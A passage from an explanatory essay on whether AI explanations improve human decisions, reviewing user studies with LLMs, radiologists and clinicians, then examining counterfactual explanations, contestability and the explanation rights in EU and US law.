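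Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) ran a smaller experiment, reported in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited 125 people who knew some science but probably not enough to solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. Without an explanation, people accepted 60 percent of the right answers and 54 percent of the wrong ones. An explanation that argued for the answer raised these figures to 74 and 58 percent. When people saw arguments both for and against the answer, they accepted 68 percent of the right answers and 47 percent of the wrong ones.

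Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their own figures for the model's chain of thought don't fit this conclusion well. People who read the chain of thought accepted 75 percent of right answers and 54 percent of wrong ones. They accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, and their overall accuracy matched that of the two-sided group. Each group had only 25 people, so chance could easily produce a difference of seven points.

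Even the two-sided explanations were much less informative than the hypothetical explanation in the earlier treatment example, which looked wrong for 60 percent of the bad advice but only 10 percent of the good advice. Participants given two-sided explanations rejected 53 percent of the wrong answers, but also 32 percent of the right ones.

Participants were also poor judges of fidelity. A different model had written the one-sided explanations after R1 had answered, yet participants said that 83 percent of these explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 percent of the chains of thought.

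Language-model explanations did much better on questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which ask people to analyse a short argument. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw only a model's answer agreed with it 62.5 percent of the time when it was right and corrected it 27.5 percent of the time when it was wrong. With explanations, these figures rose to 89.2 and 47.5 percent, though people still failed to correct more than half of the model's mistakes. The model was right on 60 percent of the questions, which means people's overall accuracy rose from about 49 to 72 percent.

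### What happens when doctors see explanations?

Doctors know far more about their task than most participants in these experiments, so they might make better use of explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some radiologists worked alone. Others saw a GPT-4 diagnosis with little or no explanation, a diagnosis with a step-by-step argument, or a ranked list of five possible diagnoses. Those who saw step-by-step arguments were the most accurate, scoring 12 percentage points higher than radiologists working alone and 7 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

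Some of the 7 points may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it argued step by step but in 15 when it gave a plain diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step arguments had no significant effect. But that comparison leaves out some cases where the model's help mattered most, and the arguments still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for the model's errors.

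The paper says that explanations help physicians find and correct the model's errors, but its figures give little support for this. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30 percent of the time when it came with a step-by-step argument, and 25 to 31 percent of the time when it came on its own. Showing doctors alternatives doesn't always seem to make them more sceptical either, since radiologists given a ranked list of possible diagnoses chose the model's wrong first suggestion 63 to 80 percent of the time.

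Studies of image explanations also report small average gains or none:

- **Skin cancer.** In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9 percent with a model's predictions and 82.7 percent when explanations accompanied them. Explanations went with better results for 34 of the dermatologists and worse results for 20.
- **Brain scans.** *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons. A model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding saliency maps brought it to 88.5 percent, which was not a significant further gain. The review rated only eight studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

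None of these averages shows what happens when a model has a systematic fault, which is when a doctor most needs a warning. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 JAMA study. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose the cause of patients' breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The clinicians were right 73 percent of the time without help. A sound model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps.

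The researchers also made deliberately biased models, including one that favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Advice from biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The heat maps highlighted parts of the X-ray that had little to do with the diagnosis. This should have alerted the clinicians, but most did not act on it.

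### Apartments with too many bathrooms

An inspectable model might avoid this problem because its users can see the rule itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in four experiments with 3,800 people who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features, and only some participants saw the weights. All versions predicted the same price for nearly every apartment, so only the presentation differed.

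People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow its predictions any more closely on ordinary apartments, where they would have done better on average by accepting them.

The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw the model's weights corrected this estimate less than people who didn't, even though they could have spotted the cause in the weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted them from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual nearly eliminated the difference between the groups.

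These participants were members of the public who saw the model's weights next to each apartment, whereas the researchers who found the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model studied the model itself before anyone used it on patients. The experiments are good evidence that we shouldn't expect busy users to find faults case by case, but much weaker evidence about what an expert can find by studying a readable model in advance.

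Earlier research had made explanations look more helpful. In one study, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51 percent of the time, and about 75 percent of the time with a model's help. The model alone was right 87 percent of the time, so anything that made people agree with it more would have improved their results. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered LSAT questions.

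On the beer reviews, the model was right 84 percent of the time and people working alone were right 82 percent of the time. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence reached 89 percent. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the model did not improve on this, with accuracy at 88 percent. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explanations helped when the model was right and hurt when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could see the model's mistakes there themselves.

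A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference. That result averages over many kinds of explanation, so some may still help a good deal.

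### Should explanations make people appeal less?

Doctors use explanations to decide what to do, but people who have lost a court case use them to decide whether to accept the result. In November 2026, University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin publicised a study in which 859 British adults imagined losing a case that a court had decided with the help of AI. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, some participants learned how the AI worked, some learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

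On a seven-point scale, participants' confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with the general explanation and 4.33 with the specific one. With explanations, the average answers to both questions were close to the middle of the scale. Similarly, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in earlier experiments, reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, that making an AI judge's decisions easier to interpret narrowed the perceived fairness gap between AI and human judges.

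When fewer people appeal, those whose appeals would have failed save time and money, but those who received wrong rulings are worse off. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* points out that letting people contest a ruling shows them respect and helps correct errors.

Imagine 1,000 people who lose their cases, 100 of them wrongly. Without explanations, half of each group appeals. With explanations, total appeals fall from 500 to 400, which could happen in two ways:

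| | Appeals against wrong rulings | Appeals against right rulings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Explanation that reassures everyone equally | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 80 | 320 | 400 |

People challenge ten fewer wrong rulings with the reassuring explanation and 30 more with the informative one. Their average intention to appeal could drop in either case.

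The general explanation reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as the specific one. This suggests that much of the effect was reassurance, because people can't tell from an account of how the AI works whether it made a mistake in a particular case. An account that described a careful process could still give them a good reason to expect fewer mistakes. But feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust, and a court can treat people respectfully and still reach the wrong decision.

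Researchers would have to give people rulings known to be right or wrong and compare how often they appeal each kind to settle the matter. They would also need to study real litigants, because people who only imagine losing a case have nothing at stake. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how AI had affected people whose cases went through an AI-assisted process in the British justice system.

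### The "false hope" objection

Two papers from 2021 argue that medicine should stop relying on post-hoc explanations for reassurance. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam called this a "false hope" in The Lancet Digital Health. Like Rudin, they objected that a heat map doesn't show what the network found in the area it highlights. If the map highlights part of a lung, a doctor is likely to assume that the network noticed what she would have looked for there. They recommended thorough testing on many different patients instead, though they accepted that developers and auditors could still use explanations.

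Boris Babic and colleagues argued in Science that a post-hoc explanation gives doctors a feeling of understanding but little real understanding, because a second procedure produces it after the model has given its output. They thought regulators should focus on whether a system is safe and effective, and ask for clinical trials where necessary.

Jabbour and colleagues' results support the first paper's prediction that heat maps won't protect doctors from a faulty model. The small gains among radiologists and dermatologists suggest that explanations can sometimes help, but neither gain clearly came from doctors catching more of the model's errors.

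Testing doesn't fully replace what people hoped to get from explanations, because a doctor can't tell from a model's good record on thousands of patients which patients it is wrong about. A confidence score gives her some guidance, and in Bansal and colleagues' experiments it did as well as an explanation. But a network can give a wrong answer a very high confidence score, especially for patients unlike those in its training data.

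### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, offers a different account of why explanations so often fail to improve decisions. It argues that an explanation helps only if it makes it easier for a person to verify the answer. Maze experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) fit this account. People saw a model's answer about which exit a maze led to, in some cases with the model's route highlighted. In difficult mazes, the highlighted route made people less likely to accept a wrong answer, because checking a route for walls is much easier than solving the maze.

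A route through a maze, like the certificates described earlier, proves the answer whether or not the model used it, so it doesn't have to reflect how the model reached that answer. Fidelity matters when people can't check the answer and must instead judge whether the model's basis for it was sound.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites the maze results and those of Bansal and colleagues as an example of conflicting findings. Differences in how easily people can check an answer may explain much of the conflict. Highlighting the positive words in a beer review saves little work for someone who can read the whole review in seconds, and it draws attention away from the negative words. An LSAT question contains everything needed to test an explanation of its answer, but Kim and colleagues' factual questions usually don't. A reader who doesn't know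 how much water the lungs contain can't judge an explanation that only states a figure.

Sometimes such an explanation gives the reader something to check. One of Theta's wrong answers was that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but it included population figures of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants were less likely to accept wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves like this. A more fluent model might make the same mistake without the contradiction, and its readers wouldn't have this clue.

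Fok and Weld's account also implies that explanations will do little to help doctors decide whether to rely on answers they can't check at the time, such as a forecast that a cancer will return.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Even an explanation that people could check doesn't help if they don't check it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that people have limited time and attention, and may accept an answer without checking it when a task demands too much of them. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tried to counter this by changing when people see the AI's advice. Their 199 participants chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

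People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were simply shown the suggestion and an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, which makes it hard to get people to adopt them. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found something similar in their third experiment, in which people estimated every price before they saw the model. Those who were then shown its weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments, though a comparison between separate experiments is only suggestive. A hospital could have its radiologists read each scan before seeing the model's answer, but then the model would save them no reading time.

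### Explanations for developers

Developers can make better use of explanations than doctors can. A doctor needs the explanation for her particular patient to be informative, whereas a developer can look through hundreds of explanations, and a single odd one may be enough to suggest a fault. LIME's list of words from message headers was useful in this way. Following a false lead takes a developer an afternoon, and a real fault stops affecting people once it is repaired.

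Bansal and colleagues cite research in which explanations also misled data scientists into trusting models too much when deciding whether to deploy them. A developer who approves a model after seeing a few sensible-looking heat maps makes the same mistake as a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis, but the developer's mistake may affect every patient the model is used on.

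## What explanation is owed to people affected by a decision?

A lender that has tested its model on thousands of past loans may have good reason to rely on it. But the applicants it refuses didn't choose to rely on the model, and the model's good record doesn't show any of them that their own refusal was correct. The lender may accept turning away 3 percent of the people who would have repaid, but each of those people is denied a loan they should have received.

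A lender that explains a refusal could be trying to do any of four things:

- justify the system, by showing that it is reasonable to use this model on applicants in general
- justify the decision, by giving good reasons for refusing this applicant
- offer recourse, by telling her what to change to get a different answer next time
- make the decision contestable, by giving her information she can use to demand a review

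Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, treat justification as a question about the whole model. Experts have to show that the model is reliable, because applicants can't be expected to test it themselves. Someone also has to show that it predicts the right thing. For example, a model may predict patients' health costs accurately but still be a poor guide to who needs care. Huang and Grote note that the philosopher Dishaw disagrees and thinks a justification must include the reasons for the particular decision. This disagreement matters because a lender with an excellent model can still refuse a particular applicant without a good reason.

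### Advice that gives no grounds for complaint

Counterfactual explanations, such as the income at which a bank would have approved a loan, have become the standard method of recourse. Wachter and colleagues hoped these explanations would also help people contest decisions. Huang and Grote argue that they usually don't, because contesting a decision requires different information from seeking recourse.

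Recourse assumes that the decision was sound and that the applicant should adapt to it. An explanation for this purpose is useful only if it mentions things she can change, such as her savings. Someone who contests a decision suspects it was wrong, and the most useful evidence often concerns things she can't change, such as her race or age. The organisation may also prefer that she doesn't find any error.

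Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom a model rejects. He would have got the job with one more year of experience, and he would also have got it if he were white. If the software counts the extra year as the smaller change, the employer will tell him only about the extra year. That explanation is true and Kenji can act on it, but it hides the discrimination. Huang and Grote think he should be able to use either counterfactual, since nobody has a neutral way to measure which change is smaller.

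To rule out discrimination, someone has to test combinations of suspicious features as well as each feature separately. A model might reject a black woman, and still reject her if she were a white woman or a black man, but accept her if she were a white man. With three such features, each with one alternative value, there are seven cases to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

Even the right counterfactual may need supporting evidence. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, did badly on personality tests when he applied for low-skilled service jobs, and employers' software screened him out. His case depended on the claim that a better test result would have got him an interview. But he also had to show that his condition explained the result and had little to do with how well he would work. Reports from earlier jobs helped him do this. Another applicant with the same result and the same counterfactual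 might have no such reports.

A sound general pattern sometimes doesn't fit the person being assessed. Huang and Grote describe Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. The model would have rated his risk lower if he ate meat, which makes sense because vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. The counterfactual gives him good grounds to object, if he knows enough medicine to see why the pattern doesn't fit him.

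Huang and Grote require the information to show a serious possibility of error, so that someone has to review the case. It doesn't have to prove that the decision was wrong.

### What one applicant could do with each explanation

The small loan network described earlier refused an applicant who earned $30,000, spent half of it on debts and had missed no payments. Her score was −0.05, and she needed more than zero. Suppose the lender's records were out of date, and she had paid off a loan that brought her debts down to 45 percent of her income. With the correct figure, the network would have given her a score of 0.145 and approved the loan.

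The lender could truthfully give her any of three counterfactuals:

- *With $2,400 more income and the same debt share, you would have got the loan.* She might look for a better-paid job, and would have no reason to suspect a mistake in her records.
- *With debts at 48.7 percent of income, you would have got the loan.* She knows that her debts are already below this, so she can tell that something is wrong.
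- *With one missed payment, you would have got the loan.* This gives her grounds to complain about the model, but software that looks only for practical advice would discard it.

A list of main factors might include "debts too high in relation to income". This would prompt her to check the lender's figure for her debts, which the first counterfactual would not. But it wouldn't tell her how far her debts would have to fall. A lender that chose only reasons that sounded sensible would also leave out her clean payment record, even though it contributed to her rejection.

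With the full rule, she would have eleven numbers and instructions for combining them. Most applicants could not use these, but an adviser with a spreadsheet could soon work out how missed payments affect the network's decision. She would still not discover the outdated record unless the lender also showed her the data it had used. If the lender had instead used its short written policy, which refuses anyone whose debts take more than 45 percent of income, she could have applied it herself and seen that her correct figure passed.

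Huang and Grote use a similar mortgage case to argue that explanations are an inefficient way to find errors in records. A bank could instead ask each applicant to confirm her data before running the model.

For other errors, Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model their own questions. The loan applicant could enter 45 percent and see the refusal turn into an approval. Behm could test his suspicion about the personality test instead of being told that a PhD would have got him the job. The number of questions would have to be limited, because someone who asks enough may be able to reconstruct the model or infer private information from its answers. Many people also wouldn't know what to ask, just as a patient with headaches may not know which habits to mention to a doctor. Huang and Grote therefore suggest that case workers with legal and statistical training help people choose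 their questions. They acknowledge that this would cost much more than sending everyone an automated one-sentence explanation.

### The right to an explanation in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations may make such decisions if a contract requires it, if the person explicitly consents or if a law with suitable safeguards allows it. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can contest it, give her point of view and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles her to a copy of her data and to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

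In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to Mondaq's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects*, the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to make or end a contract. In such cases, a credit agency can no longer rely on the argument that it only calculates scores and leaves the decisions to its customers.

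The next question was how much a credit agency has to explain. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract for €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that CK needed her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and a year of other people's scores to check the result against.

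The Court of Justice held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation, mainly so that she could contest the decision. The agency had to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. In the terms used earlier, the explanation must have fidelity. A plausible account of equal weighting is not enough if the assessment worked differently. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough by itself, and the complexity of the calculation does not excuse the agency from explaining it.

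The Court added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. This is in tension with the purpose of the right because, if Huang and Grote are correct, an agency could give CK a clear and accurate counterfactual that left her with nothing to contest. The ruling deals with outdated records, because CK has a separate right to see her data and check that they are correct. It helps someone in Kenji's position less, because he needs a counterfactual that the employer would rather not mention.

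The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a person has the final say. Under *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, people can ask for a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR remains the main route for fully automated refusals.

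It is less clear when the right begins. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but an amendment that summer postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. The amending regulation, on EUR-Lex, attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* delays only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it already applies. But the delayed rules include those for classifying a system as high-risk, so a lender could argue that nobody can use the right until those rules take effect.

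Enforcement is uncertain too. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several member states had yet to appoint the authorities that will supervise some AI systems. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from a federation of European consumer groups, calls for explanations that would let people recognise and complain about breaches of the Act, such as a lack of human oversight or biased data. That is more than the article's wording clearly requires, since a company could list the main elements of a decision without describing how it tested its model.

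### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law from the 1970s, entitles refused applicants to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons and rules out answers such as "you did not reach our qualifying score". The official commentary says that lenders must give the actual reasons, even if applicants may not see how these relate to creditworthiness. But lenders needn't explain how or why a factor counted against someone. The law therefore guarantees something like the list of main factors, which helps people find mistakes in their records but doesn't tell them how close they came to approval or what would have been enough to get it.

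In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency in charge of these rules, said in guidance that lenders could not escape the duty by using an algorithm too complex for them to explain. FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* notes that this applied even when another company supplied the model. In further guidance in 2023, the Bureau warned lenders not to pick the closest reason from a sample form if it wasn't the real one.

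The Bureau withdrew both documents on 12 May 2025. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the first, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second. The withdrawal is not necessarily final, according to SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*, and NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out that the notice didn't question the content of any of the documents. The Bureau's official statement that complexity is no excuse is no longer in effect, but the Act and the regulation still require lenders to give specific reasons, whatever kind of model they use.

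The Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) rule, in effect since 21 July, also changes which discrimination complaints the Bureau recognises, though it does not deal with statements of reasons. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* explains that the rule removes all references to disparate impact, where a practice looks neutral but harms one group more than others. Courts may not accept the Bureau's reading of the Act, and Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* notes that states such as New Jersey and Massachusetts still pursue disparate-impact cases. Where the federal rule holds, an applicant needs evidence that the lender treated her differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex, which a statement of main reasons is unlikely to provide.

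Criminal courts have required less explanation. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS risk scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores' accuracy because the formula was a trade secret, and that the scores shouldn't take his sex into account.

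In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could check the answers and criminal records that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports containing a score to warn judges about the tool's limitations, including that its formula is secret. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

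Checking the inputs can catch clerical errors, which are common in long forms, but Loomis couldn't have learned from it how much his sex had mattered. Running COMPAS again with only that entry changed would have shown the effect on his score without revealing the formula. He would still have needed to know how much the score influenced the judge. Decisions that combine a score with human judgment are harder to contest because a person can misuse a good score or correct for a bad one, and Huang and Grote leave them aside for that reason.

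### Can a decision be justified without being explained?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that opacity is the real problem. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she argues that researchers use the word "interpretability" without a clear meaning, and that people want it mostly as a means to other things, such as justified confidence in a system or protection from discrimination. There are often more direct ways to get these. An auditor who wants to know whether a model discriminates can examine its training data and compare its results for different groups, without knowing how it works inside.

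Krishnan's argument is convincing about how to justify a system, but comparing groups can miss a wrong done to one person. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for loans, and a model approves 60 of each. It would have approved five of the rejected women if their applications had listed them as men, and five of the rejected men if theirs had listed them as women. The approval rates are equal, yet ten people have good grounds for complaint. Their evidence would come from running the model again with only that entry changed, which doesn't require understanding the network. Krishnan's argument is therefore compatible with a strong right to contest decisions. It mainly challenges the assumption that such a right requires readable models.

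*Justifiability and AI* goes further and argues that a model can be trusted without any explanation, as long as its use is justified. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu think post-hoc methods can't recover the reasons that led to a decision, but that the decision is justified if there are good reasons for it.

On this view, the lender could defend its refusal of the loan applicant by pointing out that people who spend half their income on debts often fail to repay. That may be a good reason, but the network would have approved her with the same income and debts and a worse payment record, so it doesn't explain why she was treated less favourably than someone with that record. A lender that can choose its justification afterwards will usually find a respectable one. Defenders of this view could reply that a model with this flaw isn't justifiable, but to discover the flaw, someone has to find out what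 the model's decisions depend on, at least by testing it on altered cases. This dependence also matters in discrimination law, where a lender that refuses someone because of her race can't defend itself by showing that it could have refused her for a good reason.

### Trade secrets, gaming and double standards

Companies object that explanations would reveal trade secrets. In CK's case, the Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. This is better than taking the company's word for it, but it helps only if the court or regulator has the expertise to understand the information.

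A related worry is that people who know how a model works will game it. An applicant who learned that one missed payment would improve their chances of getting a loan might miss one on purpose. In that case the model is at fault, and secrecy would only protect a bad rule. Paying off debts to qualify is different, because it makes someone a safer borrower. The harder cases involve features that people can change without becoming more likely to repay. Huang and Grote cite research suggesting that privileged people find such changes easier, so openness could increase inequality.

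Other critics see a double standard, since banks and public offices have rarely explained their decisions as fully as some people now expect of algorithms. A loan officer may be no better at reporting what influenced her than the shoppers who chose stockings by their position. In American credit law, at least, the standard is the same, because lenders have to give specific reasons whether a person or a model made the decision. But models are easier to test, which is a good argument for asking more of them. A tester can change only the applicant's sex and rerun a model in seconds, whereas a loan officer asked to decide the same case again would remember the first time.

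Case workers and individual reviews would cost much more than that. Some critics would rather have independent institutions establish that models are safe, as regulators do for medicines. Huang and Grote reply that this leaves the affected person with nothing she can do for herself. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, proposes a middle position, in which developers and organisations have a duty to make algorithms explicable but other duties can sometimes outweigh it. A hospital may be right to use the more accurate of two diagnostic models even if nobody can explain it, and an emergency service may have no time for explanations. Cheon adds that these trade-offs are legitimate only if the people affected accept them. Neither excuse helps the lender much. It can take a day to answer the applicant, and a more accurate model would still have refused her if it had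 used the wrong figure for her debts.
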